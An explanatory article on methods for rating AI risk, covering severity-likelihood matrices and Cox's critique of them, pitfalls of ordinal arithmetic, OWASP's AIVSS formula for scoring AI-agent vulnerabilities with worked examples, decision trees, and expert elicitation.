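# How AI systems are rated for risk: criteria, evidence and the record behind a score

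## What a risk rating is and what can be checked

A risk rating is a grade, level or number that states how risky someone judges an AI system, or the company behind it, to be. Consumer groups publish ratings for parents, researchers publish them for one another, and legislators write risk levels into law to decide which duties a developer has. The American non-profit Common Sense Media, for example, lists ChatGPT 5 as "High Risk", Meta AI as "Unacceptable Risk" and AI teacher assistants as "Moderate Risk" on its *Youth AI Safety Institute* page. To assign those labels, someone had to decide what to test, which harms to count and how bad each harm is. An outsider can check some of those decisions against evidence, but can only agree or disagree with the ones that are judgements.

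Suppose a school district is deciding whether to allow a chatbot that answers pupils' homework questions. It asks a specialist in educational software, who spends an afternoon with the chatbot and reports only that the risk is "moderate". A second specialist does the same and reports that it is "high". Both may know their field well, but the district can't tell whether they disagree about what the chatbot does, how often it does it, or how much it matters, so it can only pick the specialist it trusts more.

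### The parts of a rating

Even a one-word rating has six parts: the thing rated, the harms counted, the criteria, the evidence, the aggregation rule and the published statement. The specialist may never have written them down.

A risk rating may cover a model (the trained network itself), a finished product, a use of a product, or a company, and a rating of one does not carry over to another. Srivastava (2026) argues in *R-BED*, a proposed evaluation method, that a decision to deploy concerns a "configured system", meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. A model with good test scores can still be connected to a tool that moves money, with an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. Common Sense Media rates products for a similar reason. Its testers use child or teen accounts where they can, with the protections for that age switched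 on, according to *How we conduct AI risk assessments*.

The European Union's AI Act mostly assigns risk levels to uses of AI. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes three levels that the legislator fixed in advance: unacceptable (prohibited), high (subject to mandatory requirements) and minimal. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), working from a 2023 draft, counted four because they put systems such as chatbots, which must do little more than disclose that they are AI, in a separate level. They objected that a rating based largely on the area of application misses differences between real situations, and proposed looking at the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are and what responses are in place. The objection is persuasive for the homework chatbot, which poses different risks in a supervised classroom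 than it does when a distressed thirteen-year-old uses it at midnight.

A rating also needs a version and a date. Axios, in *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024), reported that Common Sense Media had rated the teen version of Google's Gemini "low risk". The organisation later listed Gemini with Teen Protections as "High Risk". The product, the tests or the standard may have changed, and a parent cannot tell which from the two labels alone.

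A criterion is a stated question or condition that a rater scores evidence against, such as "When a pupil mentions self-harm, does the chatbot point to help?" A rubric is the written description of what earns each score. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) uses a fairly strict rubric that grades statements by medical chatbots from 0 (no potential for harm) to 5 (life-threatening if someone acts on it without supervision). The grade depends on what could happen if a patient acted on the statement, so a factually correct answer can still get a high harm score.

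That 0-to-5 scale is ordinal, meaning its steps are in order but not necessarily equally far apart. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. This limits the choice of aggregation rule, the rule for combining several scores into one. The medical rubric takes the worst score, which depends only on the order of the steps. Common Sense Media, which scores products on eight principles, also doesn't average its scores, because strength in one area could then offset a failure that kills someone.

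### Severity and likelihood

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Likelihood is how probable or frequent the harm is, and a likelihood figure means little without a stated period and amount of use. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of severity and likelihood, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a different scheme, which multiplies likelihood, severity and a third factor, observability, to give a score from 1 to 64.

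The pairing of severity and probability comes from military engineering. The American military's 1969 standard on system safety defined levels of hazard but had no scale for probability. Its replacement, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), defined risk by both severity and probability, and took severity to mean the worst potential consequence. A 1984 revision combined the two scales in a table, now called a risk matrix, and a 1993 revision added example numbers for the probability levels. *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, by McAllister and Turner, traces this history and reports that a committee chose the numbers. The limit of one in a million came from munitions work and "seemed unapproachable".

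Similar rankings spread to industrial reliability and computer security, where the Common Vulnerability Scoring System grades software flaws from 0 to 10. AI researchers also began documenting their data and models. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which describe the text used to develop a language system. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short standard descriptions of a model, in 2019.

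For most AI harms, likelihood is the weaker half of the rating. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found ample documentation of scams, fraud and blackmail that use AI-generated content, but little systematic data on how common or severe such harms are. Raters fill this gap themselves. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), they assign a score based on the available evidence, expert judgement and professional experience, rather than defining a likelihood function in the statistical sense.

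### The homework chatbot, rated again

Suppose the district now asks the first specialist to start over and write everything down. She rates one version of the chatbot, on a pupil's account with default settings. She considers three harms, logs 700 test exchanges and uses Common Sense Media's published risk matrix, which has five levels each for consequence, likelihood and resulting risk. Common Sense Media doesn't give percentages for its likelihood levels, so she sets her own: "unlikely" means a failure in under 1% of tests, "infrequent" 1–5%, "occasional" 5–20%, "probable" 20–50% and "expected" over 50%. The overall rating is the worst risk level she finds for any of the three harms.

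| Harm counted | Severity | Failures in testing | Likelihood | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a wrong answer with confidence | Limited | 36 of 400 (9%) | Occasional | Low |
| Writes the whole assignment when asked | Limited | 62 of 100 (62%) | Expected | Moderate |
| Misses a pupil's mention of self-harm | Significant | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | Unlikely | Moderate |

The overall rating is "moderate", the same word as before. But the second specialist, who still thinks "high", now has something to argue with.

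She might notice that all 200 messages about self-harm were plain statements, whereas teenagers often hint. She can settle that dispute about evidence by writing fifty indirect messages and testing the chatbot on them. She might also say that 200 messages are too few, and she would be right. One miss in 200 is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%, which would move the harm to "infrequent" and the chatbot's rating to "high". More testing would narrow that range. Or she might object that the list of harms leaves out privacy and emotional dependence, and the two of them can then add rows for those harms.

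Her last objection is that a missed mention of self-harm is "severe", because a child may die. The borrowed matrix rates a severe harm "high" even when it is unlikely, so changing this one word changes the whole rating, and more tests would not help decide whether the harm is severe. The chatbot would be rated "high" even though its detection rate of 99.5% would comfortably clear the 95% minimum that Common Sense Media currently sets for clear crisis disclosures.

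The matrix also contains a less visible judgement about how much weight to give different harms. It puts a chatbot that writes 62% of assignments on request at the same level as one that misses one cry for help in 200. Somebody may have decided that these are equally serious, but more likely nobody did and the equivalence results from how the grid is laid out. The cut-off points between likelihood levels are also choices, as is the level at which the district would refuse the product. The *Map* section of the AI risk management playbook from NIST, the US standards agency, leaves the choice of refusal level to the organisation concerned unless existing rules or sector guidance already settle it. Common Sense Media acknowledges that its ratings reflect the judgement of its researchers and advisers and "are not the mechanical output of a formula".

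A written record lets readers find each judgement behind a rating and try a different one. The rating still depends on judgement, and it may be no better than one made without a record. A written record can also show what the rater left out. In the *Measure* section of its playbook, NIST asks organisations to list the risks they will not measure and to justify each omission.

### From a test result to a harm

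The 62 finished assignments show what the chatbot did in a test. They are evidence about both its capability, meaning what it can do, and its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. Raters often confuse the two. The chatbot can write a whole essay, but whether it does so when a pupil asks for help with one paragraph is a matter of propensity.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal reason to measure capability and propensity differently. In standard test theory, more capability always means a better chance of success on a task. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, so the paper models the chance of success as high inside an "ideal band" and lower on either side. A chatbot that is slow to notice distress will miss pupils in trouble, and one that is too quick will alert the school counsellor about pupils who are only writing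 about *Hamlet*. In the paper's experiments, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools under pressure, found general capability "largely decoupled" from the propensity to act safely. A capability score is therefore a poor substitute for a safety rating. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires developers to look beyond capabilities to propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (present invented material as fact).

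Harm is a further step. Srivastava separates a failure from the harm that may follow, and writes the expected loss from one kind of failure, per session or other unit of use, as a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity, given harm

In the earlier example of missed messages, suppose one session in 2,000 includes a mention of self-harm and the chatbot misses one mention in 200. It then misses a mention in one session in 400,000, or 2.5 times a month over a million monthly sessions. If a separate filter catches four in five of those messages and alerts a counsellor, about one message every two months still goes unnoticed by both. The risk before the filter is the inherent risk, and the risk that remains after it is the residual risk. Both figures count missed messages, not injuries, and no test of the chatbot can show how often a missed message leads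 to an injury.

A rating should state which of the two risks it describes, since a good filter can make them very different. Srivastava would count a safeguard only after evidence that it works under realistic failure conditions, and would keep a system in the "high-consequence" class however good its safeguards are. He also restricts the formula to losses in real units, such as money or hours of outage, which rules out levels like "limited" and "severe". The formula covers only harm that begins with a failure. It leaves out the harm to a pupil who learns less because a chatbot writes essays on request, since the chatbot may be working exactly as its maker intended.

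### Reliability and validity

Any score in the table can be judged on its reliability and validity. A score is reliable if the same procedure gives the same result when repeated. Chatbots can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, which is why Common Sense Media often runs a prompt several times. Human scorers vary too. A score is valid if it measures the risk it is supposed to measure. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) makes the same distinction between agreement under the same conditions and agreement with the intended quantity. If the chatbot catches 199 of the 200 plain messages every week, the result is highly reliable, but it is not a valid measure of how the chatbot treats pupils who hint.

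*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that, strictly speaking, validity applies to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The score of 199 out of 200 is good evidence that the chatbot recognises plain statements, but poor evidence that it is safe for unhappy teenagers. Following the psychologist Samuel Messick, the paper names two main threats to validity. A test may leave out part of what it should cover, as this one does, or its scores may depend on something other than what it is meant to measure.

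The second threat occurs in published AI tests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring method. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. For safety benchmarks that shared a concept, the rankings often agreed only weakly. The tests may still be sound, because two teams can reasonably mean different things by "bias". The results for BBQ, a test of social bias, are harder to excuse. Its accuracy rankings were closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, so a rater who copies that figure into a "fairness" row may be recording how well the model reasons.

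A valid test result does not establish what happens outside the test either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, they also warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk. Raters therefore draw on four kinds of evidence, often in combination. For the homework chatbot, these would be expert judgement (the specialist's own estimate of what could go wrong), company documents (what the maker has published about its safeguards), tests (the 700 logged exchanges) and recorded incidents (reports of pupils the chatbot has harmed).

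## What the arithmetic of a risk score can and cannot show

Some properties of a rating follow from its scoring rule alone, before anyone tests a system. The grid borrowed for the homework chatbot put two very different harms at the same level, and a different grid might have separated them. But no grid puts every pair of risks in the right order, and using a formula instead creates other problems.

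### Cox's critique of risk matrices

By 2008, national and international standards had led many organisations to adopt risk matrices, for purposes including counter-terrorism and highway construction. Cox found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions, and so examined their mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). The standard of comparison is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. According to Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, many people believe that the levels in a matrix reflect an underlying ranking by expected loss.

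A two-by-two matrix can show that they may not. Probability and loss each run from 0 to 1, and each scale is cut at 0.5. A hazard below both cuts is "low", a hazard above both is "high", and a hazard above only one is "medium".

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Level | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | Low | 0.20 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.09 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | Low | 0.0025 |

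Hazard A has more than twice the expected loss of hazard B but gets a lower risk level. It gets the same level as hazard C, although its expected loss is about 80 times C's. Cox calls this second effect "range compression".

Moving the category boundaries would not remove the inconsistency, although Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) attributes it to arbitrary boundaries. Some "low" hazards just under both boundaries will still have a higher expected loss than some "medium" hazards that are just over one boundary and close to zero on the other scale. This happens because hazards with equal expected loss lie along a curve, while the categories have straight edges. A finer grid makes the errors smaller but does not eliminate them.

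The levels also give a reliable order for very few pairs of hazards. If hazards are spread evenly over the small matrix, only pairs with one "low" and one "high" hazard are certain to be ordered correctly, and these make up one pair in eight. Cox puts the share at less than 10% for typical matrices.

Risk matrices perform worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common, and Cox calls them "worse than useless" in such cases. Suppose probability and loss add up to 0.75 for every hazard on a list. If both values lie between 0.25 and 0.5, the matrix rates the hazard "low", and its expected loss is more than 0.125. The matrix rates every other hazard "medium", with an expected loss below 0.125. A manager who deals with the "medium" hazards first therefore picks the smaller risks every time, and would do better by choosing at random.

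That list is contrived, and real hazards are more scattered. Still, severe harms are often rare, partly because people work hardest to prevent them. The homework chatbot fits this pattern because it often writes essays for students, while the more severe harm of missing a cry for help is rare.

Cox also objects that an organisation cannot use matrix levels to decide where to spend money on safeguards. In the small matrix, cutting the probability of hazard A from 0.45 to 0.05 removes almost nine-tenths of its expected loss but leaves its level unchanged, while cutting another hazard's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 barely reduces its expected loss but lowers its level. Cox's other objection is that when the consequences of a harm are uncertain, nobody can rate its severity objectively, and two people may give opposite ratings to the same risk. A wrong answer from a homework chatbot usually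 loses a pupil one mark, but a wrong answer about mixing household chemicals could put someone in hospital, so one rater may score the usual result and another the worst one.

### What the defenders of matrices reply

Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that risk matrices have many limitations, and that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings with them. But Talbot says they help workshop groups reach a timely result, stay on track, set priorities with some consistency and have a discussion that is "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". In a separate reply to the critics, Talbot agrees with most of their findings but objects to their scope. Talbot argues that studying a poorly defined matrix without its inputs does not show how it performs in practice, just as a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose does not show how people use the drug.

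This is a reasonable defence of a matrix in a workshop. A team that knows hazard A has a probability of 0.45 and a loss of 0.45 doesn't need a matrix. Teams use one when they have only rough impressions, and the errors the boxes introduce may then be smaller than the errors in those impressions. The defence is much weaker for a published AI rating, because a parent who reads "moderate" on a website wasn't at the workshop and sees only the level.

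Cox asked for caution and "careful explanations of embedded judgments". *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and argues for replacing the levels with numerical ranges and probability distributions, so that the uncertainty stays visible throughout the analysis. This is better in principle, but for many AI harms nobody has the data to fill in the distributions, and a rater who has to supply them will be putting precise numbers on guesses. An honest range might run from "almost never" to "weekly", which would at least show the reader how uncertain the estimate is.

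### Adding and multiplying levels

Many schemes assign numbers to levels and calculate with them. But the levels are ordinal, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well as labels, and a conclusion that depends on which numbers were chosen is not about risk.

Suppose one product scores "medium" on three criteria, and another scores "high" on one and "low" on two. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the products average 2.0 and 1.7, so the first looks riskier. If high counts as 5 instead, the same ratings average 2.0 and 2.3, and the second looks riskier.

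Multiplication has the same weakness. On five-point scales, a harm with severity 1 and likelihood 5 scores 5, and a harm with severity 2 and likelihood 3 scores 6. But designers often make each step a fixed multiple of the one below. If each step on both scales means ten times as much, the first harm has ten times the expected loss of the second, despite its lower score. A scheme with steps like these should add the level numbers, because they act as exponents, and adding exponents multiplies the quantities they represent. A scheme that multiplies levels, such as the 1-to-64 scheme described earlier, therefore needs to state what a step means.

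The rule for combining scores can matter as much as the scores. Here three imaginary chatbots each have harm scores from 0 (none) to 5 (worst) on three criteria.

| Chatbot | Privacy | Accuracy | Self-harm | Average | Average, self-harm counted twice | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 4 |

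Chatbot B is the safest by the plain average, C by the weighted average, and A by the worst score. The choice of cut-off can also change which one looks safest. If a score of 3 counts as a failure, A fails all three criteria, while B and C fail one each. If failure starts at 4, A is the only one that passes all three.

Of these rules, only taking the worst score always ranks systems the same way after the scores are relabelled, provided the relabelling is the same for every criterion. But it gives a chatbot with scores of 1, 1 and 5 the same result as one with three 5s. It also assumes that a 5 for privacy is as bad as a 5 for self-harm, which somebody has to decide. Eight to Late reports a similar complaint from the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard about weighted scores, which many standards endorse even though both the scores and the weights can be highly subjective.

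### CVSS, and a formula for AI agents

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard severity score for software flaws. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complicated the attack is, what access it needs and whether a user has to do something. The set also covers how badly the attack would damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and of other systems connected to it.

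According to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, the designers of the current version, CVSS 4.0, sorted the possible combinations of answers into groups of similar severity, and experts judged how severe each group is. The calculator looks up the group's score and subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst member of the group. The result, from 0.0 to 10.0, is a careful expert ranking rather than a measurement of damage. Showing whether attackers actually exploit the flaws with high scores would take evidence from outside the calculation.

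An AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools, can make an ordinary flaw worse. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is an attempt to score that difference. The project released version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

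The rater begins with the CVSS score and then scores ten features of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). They are its autonomy, its tools, its reliance on natural language, its use of context, the unpredictability of its behaviour, its opacity, its memory, its ability to switch identities, its links with other agents and its ability to modify itself. A rubric defines each step. For tools, read-only access scores 0, tightly limited permission to make changes scores 0.5, and broad, powerful access scores 1. The sum of the ten scores goes into two equations:

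uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because many attacks on agents are written in plain language, and other AI agents can quickly turn a published description into a working attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, and lower scores are Low.

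One of OWASP's worked cases is a cascading failure. An attacker sends a crafted message to a company's customer-service agent, which passes it on and pushes the agents behind it into error states. OWASP gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.1. Six of the ten features get a full point and four get half, for a factor sum of 8.0. The gap between 7.1 and 10 is 2.9, so the uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97, or 2.25. With no credit for safeguards, the total is 9.35, which OWASP reports as 9.4 and rates Critical.

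Because OWASP prints every input, a reader can quarrel with them one at a time. For example, the CVSS answers include a high loss of availability in the first agent, although OWASP's explanation is that this agent "just passes the message". The reader can also change one choice at a time and leave the rest alone:

| Choice | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's own inputs, version 0.8 | 9.4 | Critical |
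| No known exploit (threat multiplier 0.50) | 8.3 | High |
| Partial safeguards (mitigation factor 0.83) | 7.8 | High |
| Averaging rule from version 0.5 | 7.3 | High |
| Strong safeguards (mitigation factor 0.67) | 6.3 | Medium |

### Which choices move the score

The ten features take up most of the rubric, but a half-point change in one of them moves the cascading-failure score by only 0.14. A rater would have to take off three half-points to lower the score from Critical to High. Changing the description of the safeguards from "weak" to "strong" lowers the score by 3.1 points.

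The mitigation factor also caps the score. The maximum of ten, multiplied by 0.67 for "strong" safeguards, is 6.7, so even the most severe flaw in a system with those safeguards cannot score above Medium. With "partial" safeguards, no flaw can be rated Critical. OWASP counts safeguards as "strong" only if someone has validated them and they hold under real operating conditions. A rater can gather evidence on whether a system meets that standard, but the designers chose the 0.67 factor by consensus. OWASP calls it provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from real deployments. OWASP argues that no safeguard can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour, which is a good reason to limit the discount but would support a factor of 0.5 or 0.8 equally well.

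A little algebra shows what the rest of the formula does. Before the mitigation factor, it is the same as

score = (1 − k) × CVSS + k × 10, where k = (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The score is a weighted average of the flaw's CVSS score and the number 10. In the cascading-failure case, k is 0.776, so the 10 gets about 78% of the weight. A nearly harmless flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 and the same factor sum would score 7.8, which is rated High.

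This pushes scores together near the top. OWASP's ten worked cases have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their final scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High. The bands are therefore of little help to a security team deciding which of the ten to fix first. This is the same range compression that Cox described in risk matrices, though this scheme doesn't use a matrix.

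The lowest of the ten is a case where an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate results. Its CVSS score is 2.1 and its final score is 7.1. OWASP interprets a large uplift like this as a sign that the main source of risk is the agent's deployment rather than the technical flaw, and recommends limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory rather than focusing on a patch. That may well be good advice, but the 5.0-point uplift is not independent evidence for it, because the designers had already decided how much weight to give the deployment.

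### What changed between two versions

Version 0.5 of AIVSS instead averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. With version 0.8's inputs for the cascading failure, that gives (7.1 + 8.0) ÷ 2 × 0.97, or 7.3. OWASP's own figure at the time was 7.1, because it used a slightly different list of features and a factor sum of 7.5. The designers defended the equal weights on the principle that the technical flaw and the agent around it matter equally.

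Under this principle, a severe vulnerability could receive a moderate score. In another worked example, an attacker plants malicious code in a software library and takes over any machine that starts an agent built with it. The CVSS score is 9.3. The agent's abilities hardly matter to the attack, so OWASP gave it a factor sum of 1.0, and averaging the two brought the final score down to 5.0, or Medium. OWASP wrote that the low factor sum "correctly moderates" the CVSS score, but it is hard to see why taking over a machine should be less serious because the software on it is an AI agent. Version 0.8 removes this problem by treating the CVSS score as a floor, at least until the mitigation factor is applied.

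The same case now scores 9.7, Critical. OWASP changed the rule and also rated the features differently, which raised the factor sum from 1.0 to 6.5. The new rule alone would have made the case Critical, because it gives 9.4 with the old factor sum. The old rule with the new factor sum gives 7.7, High. The old factor sum was not very settled, since a later passage in version 0.5 gives it as 2.0 and the final score as 5.5.

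Across the ten cases, version 0.5 produced four High ratings, five Medium and one Low, while version 0.8 produced none below High. Some of the scenarios and CVSS scores also changed, but anyone who compared the labels without the formulas might conclude that AI agents had become much more dangerous between versions.

OWASP also states in version 0.5 that it "adjusted" the factor scores "to align with the specified risk ranking". The experts had a ranking in mind and chose scores that roughly reproduced it. Checking a formula against expert opinion is a sensible way to build one, but the scores cannot confirm the ranking because they were chosen to fit it.

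The choice of version affects the ratings in later research. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments, and rates eight of them High in at least one type of deployment. It uses the averaging rule from version 0.5, although version 0.8 was already out. One threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 was rated 6.3, which is Medium. Under version 0.8 it could not have scored below 8.9 unless the raters gave credit for safeguards. Aviv and colleagues consulted eight experts on the separate question of whether other raters would choose the same inputs.

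### OWASP's own warnings

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are not interval data, so the step from 5.0 to 6.0 need not mean the same as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. It tells users not to average scores across findings, because the result "has no meaningful interpretation". It also tells them to go by the bands and ignore the decimals, so a 9.4 and a 9.7 have equal priority.

The warnings are sound, but they also apply to the formula. The factor sum adds ten ordinal scores, which treats partial autonomy and a partial ability to self-modify as equal amounts of the same thing. It is not obvious what justifies this addition if users should not average the final scores. The formula's first step also subtracts a CVSS score from 10, which makes sense only if the distances between CVSS scores are meaningful.

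A fair test is to change the numbers assigned to the labels and see whether the result holds. If a "partial" feature counted as 0.25 instead of 0.5, the factor sum for the cascading failure would fall to 7.0 and the score to 9.1, which is still Critical. If it counted as 0, the score would be 8.8, which is High. The band is fairly robust here, and a designer could run the same check on every case before publishing a formula.

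Relying on the bands also makes small differences matter at their edges. OWASP treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent but tells users to act on the only slightly larger difference between 6.8 and 7.2, because it crosses from Medium to High. OWASP took the band edges from CVSS so that the two systems would look consistent, but it warns that their scores are not directly comparable.

### A decision tree instead of a number

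OWASP is also working with partners on a companion method that uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) instead of producing a score. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) describes SSVC as a decision tree that its developers meant to remedy perceived shortcomings of CVSS. The user answers a few questions and follows the branches to a recommended action. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has its own tree for governments and operators of critical infrastructure. According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, the tree has five inputs, including whether attackers already exploit the flaw and how it might affect public well-being, and four outcomes: Track, Track*, Attend and Act. "Act" means that an organisation's leaders should get involved and fix the flaw as soon as possible.

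An unfinished draft of a tree for AI agents, CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, comes from a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It has three inputs. Exploitation may be absent, publicly demonstrated or active. The agent may be a "copilot" under close human oversight, a "specialist" with autonomy in a defined area, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems and modify its own logic. The possible damage may be contained, significant or critical. Together these make 27 combinations, and each leads to one of four priorities: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. For flaws with a publicly demonstrated exploit, the draft gives these answers:

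| Type of agent | Contained damage | Significant damage | Critical damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Specialist | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Prime mover | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |

OWASP's cascading failure belongs in this table because its threat multiplier of 0.97 corresponds to a demonstrated exploit. The draft's definition of "significant" damage includes cascading failures within a business unit, which fits the case well. Two raters might disagree about whether the customer-service agents are specialists or prime movers, but at that damage level the priority is "out-of-cycle" for both. If they rated the damage as contained or critical, the draft would give the two types different priorities.

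A tree like this involves no sums, so it avoids the problem of arithmetic on ordinal levels. But Cox's criticism of risk matrices still applies, because the tree is in effect a risk matrix with a third dimension. Two flaws with the same three answers may still differ greatly in expected loss. Somebody also had to choose each of the 27 outcomes. The draft has no separate input for safeguards, although the mitigation factor had the largest effect of any choice in the cascading-failure case. Human oversight counts only as part of the definition of a copilot. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends that organisations judge the type of agent once for a whole system and review it periodically, whereas AIVSS 0.8 scores the ten features again for each flaw.

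OWASP wants organisations to use the tree and the score together "rather than as alternatives", with the tree turning a severity band into a decision that suits the organisation. However, agreement between the two may not be independent confirmation, because they can share inputs. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) shows how to fill in some of the inputs to CISA's tree from older versions of CVSS. Its rule treats an attack as automatable if it works over a network, has low complexity and needs no action from a user. OWASP rated the complexity of the cascading-failure attack as high, so by the same logic the attack is not automatable. Rating the complexity as low would change both the tree's automatability input and the CVSS score.

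## Ratings built on expert judgement and risk models

When data are missing, raters often ask experts for the scores that make up a rating. An expert may answer with a single word, such as "moderate". Structured elicitation instead records experts' estimates, with ranges and reasons, so that other people can examine them and later compare them with what happened.

### From an impression to a recorded estimate

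Suppose the district wants to know how the homework chatbot responds when pupils only hint at self-harm, but has no time to run a test. It first writes a precise question: of 1,000 such messages sent from a pupil's account with default settings, how many would get a reply that doesn't point to help? If it asked whether the chatbot is "good with vulnerable pupils", the two specialists might interpret the question differently.

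Both specialists answer alone, so that the less confident one doesn't just follow the other. They give the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number and a best guess, and then say how confident they are that the range contains the true figure. They write down their reasons. After seeing and discussing each other's answers, they make a second private estimate. The figures here are invented.

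| | First estimate (range) | Confidence in range | Reason | Second estimate (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 60 (20–150) | 80% | It caught 199 of 200 plain messages | 120 (40–250) |
| Second specialist | 300 (100–500) | 70% | Teenagers hint with jokes and song lyrics | 240 (100–450) |

The specialists' best guesses in the second round average 180 in 1,000. They still differ by a factor of two, but the district now knows that the specialists disagree about how pupils hint, and it can collect examples.

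This procedure follows the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds the organisers show them the group's answers and reasons. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the feedback helps remove disagreements that come only from misread definitions. Delphi studies often aim for consensus. Under IDEA, experts talk to each other directly but don't have to agree or change their estimates, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The organisers then combine the final estimates.

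### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method to compare 24 kinds of AI risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries by emailing people in a database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, publishing an open sign-up form, and approaching others through professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of the 826 people invited by email or nomination, 163 took part, which suggests that about two in five of the 272 experts came through the open form or professional networks.

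The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

| Domain | Risks rated |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
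| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Society and environment | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ran from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. Two of them show how it worked:

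| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

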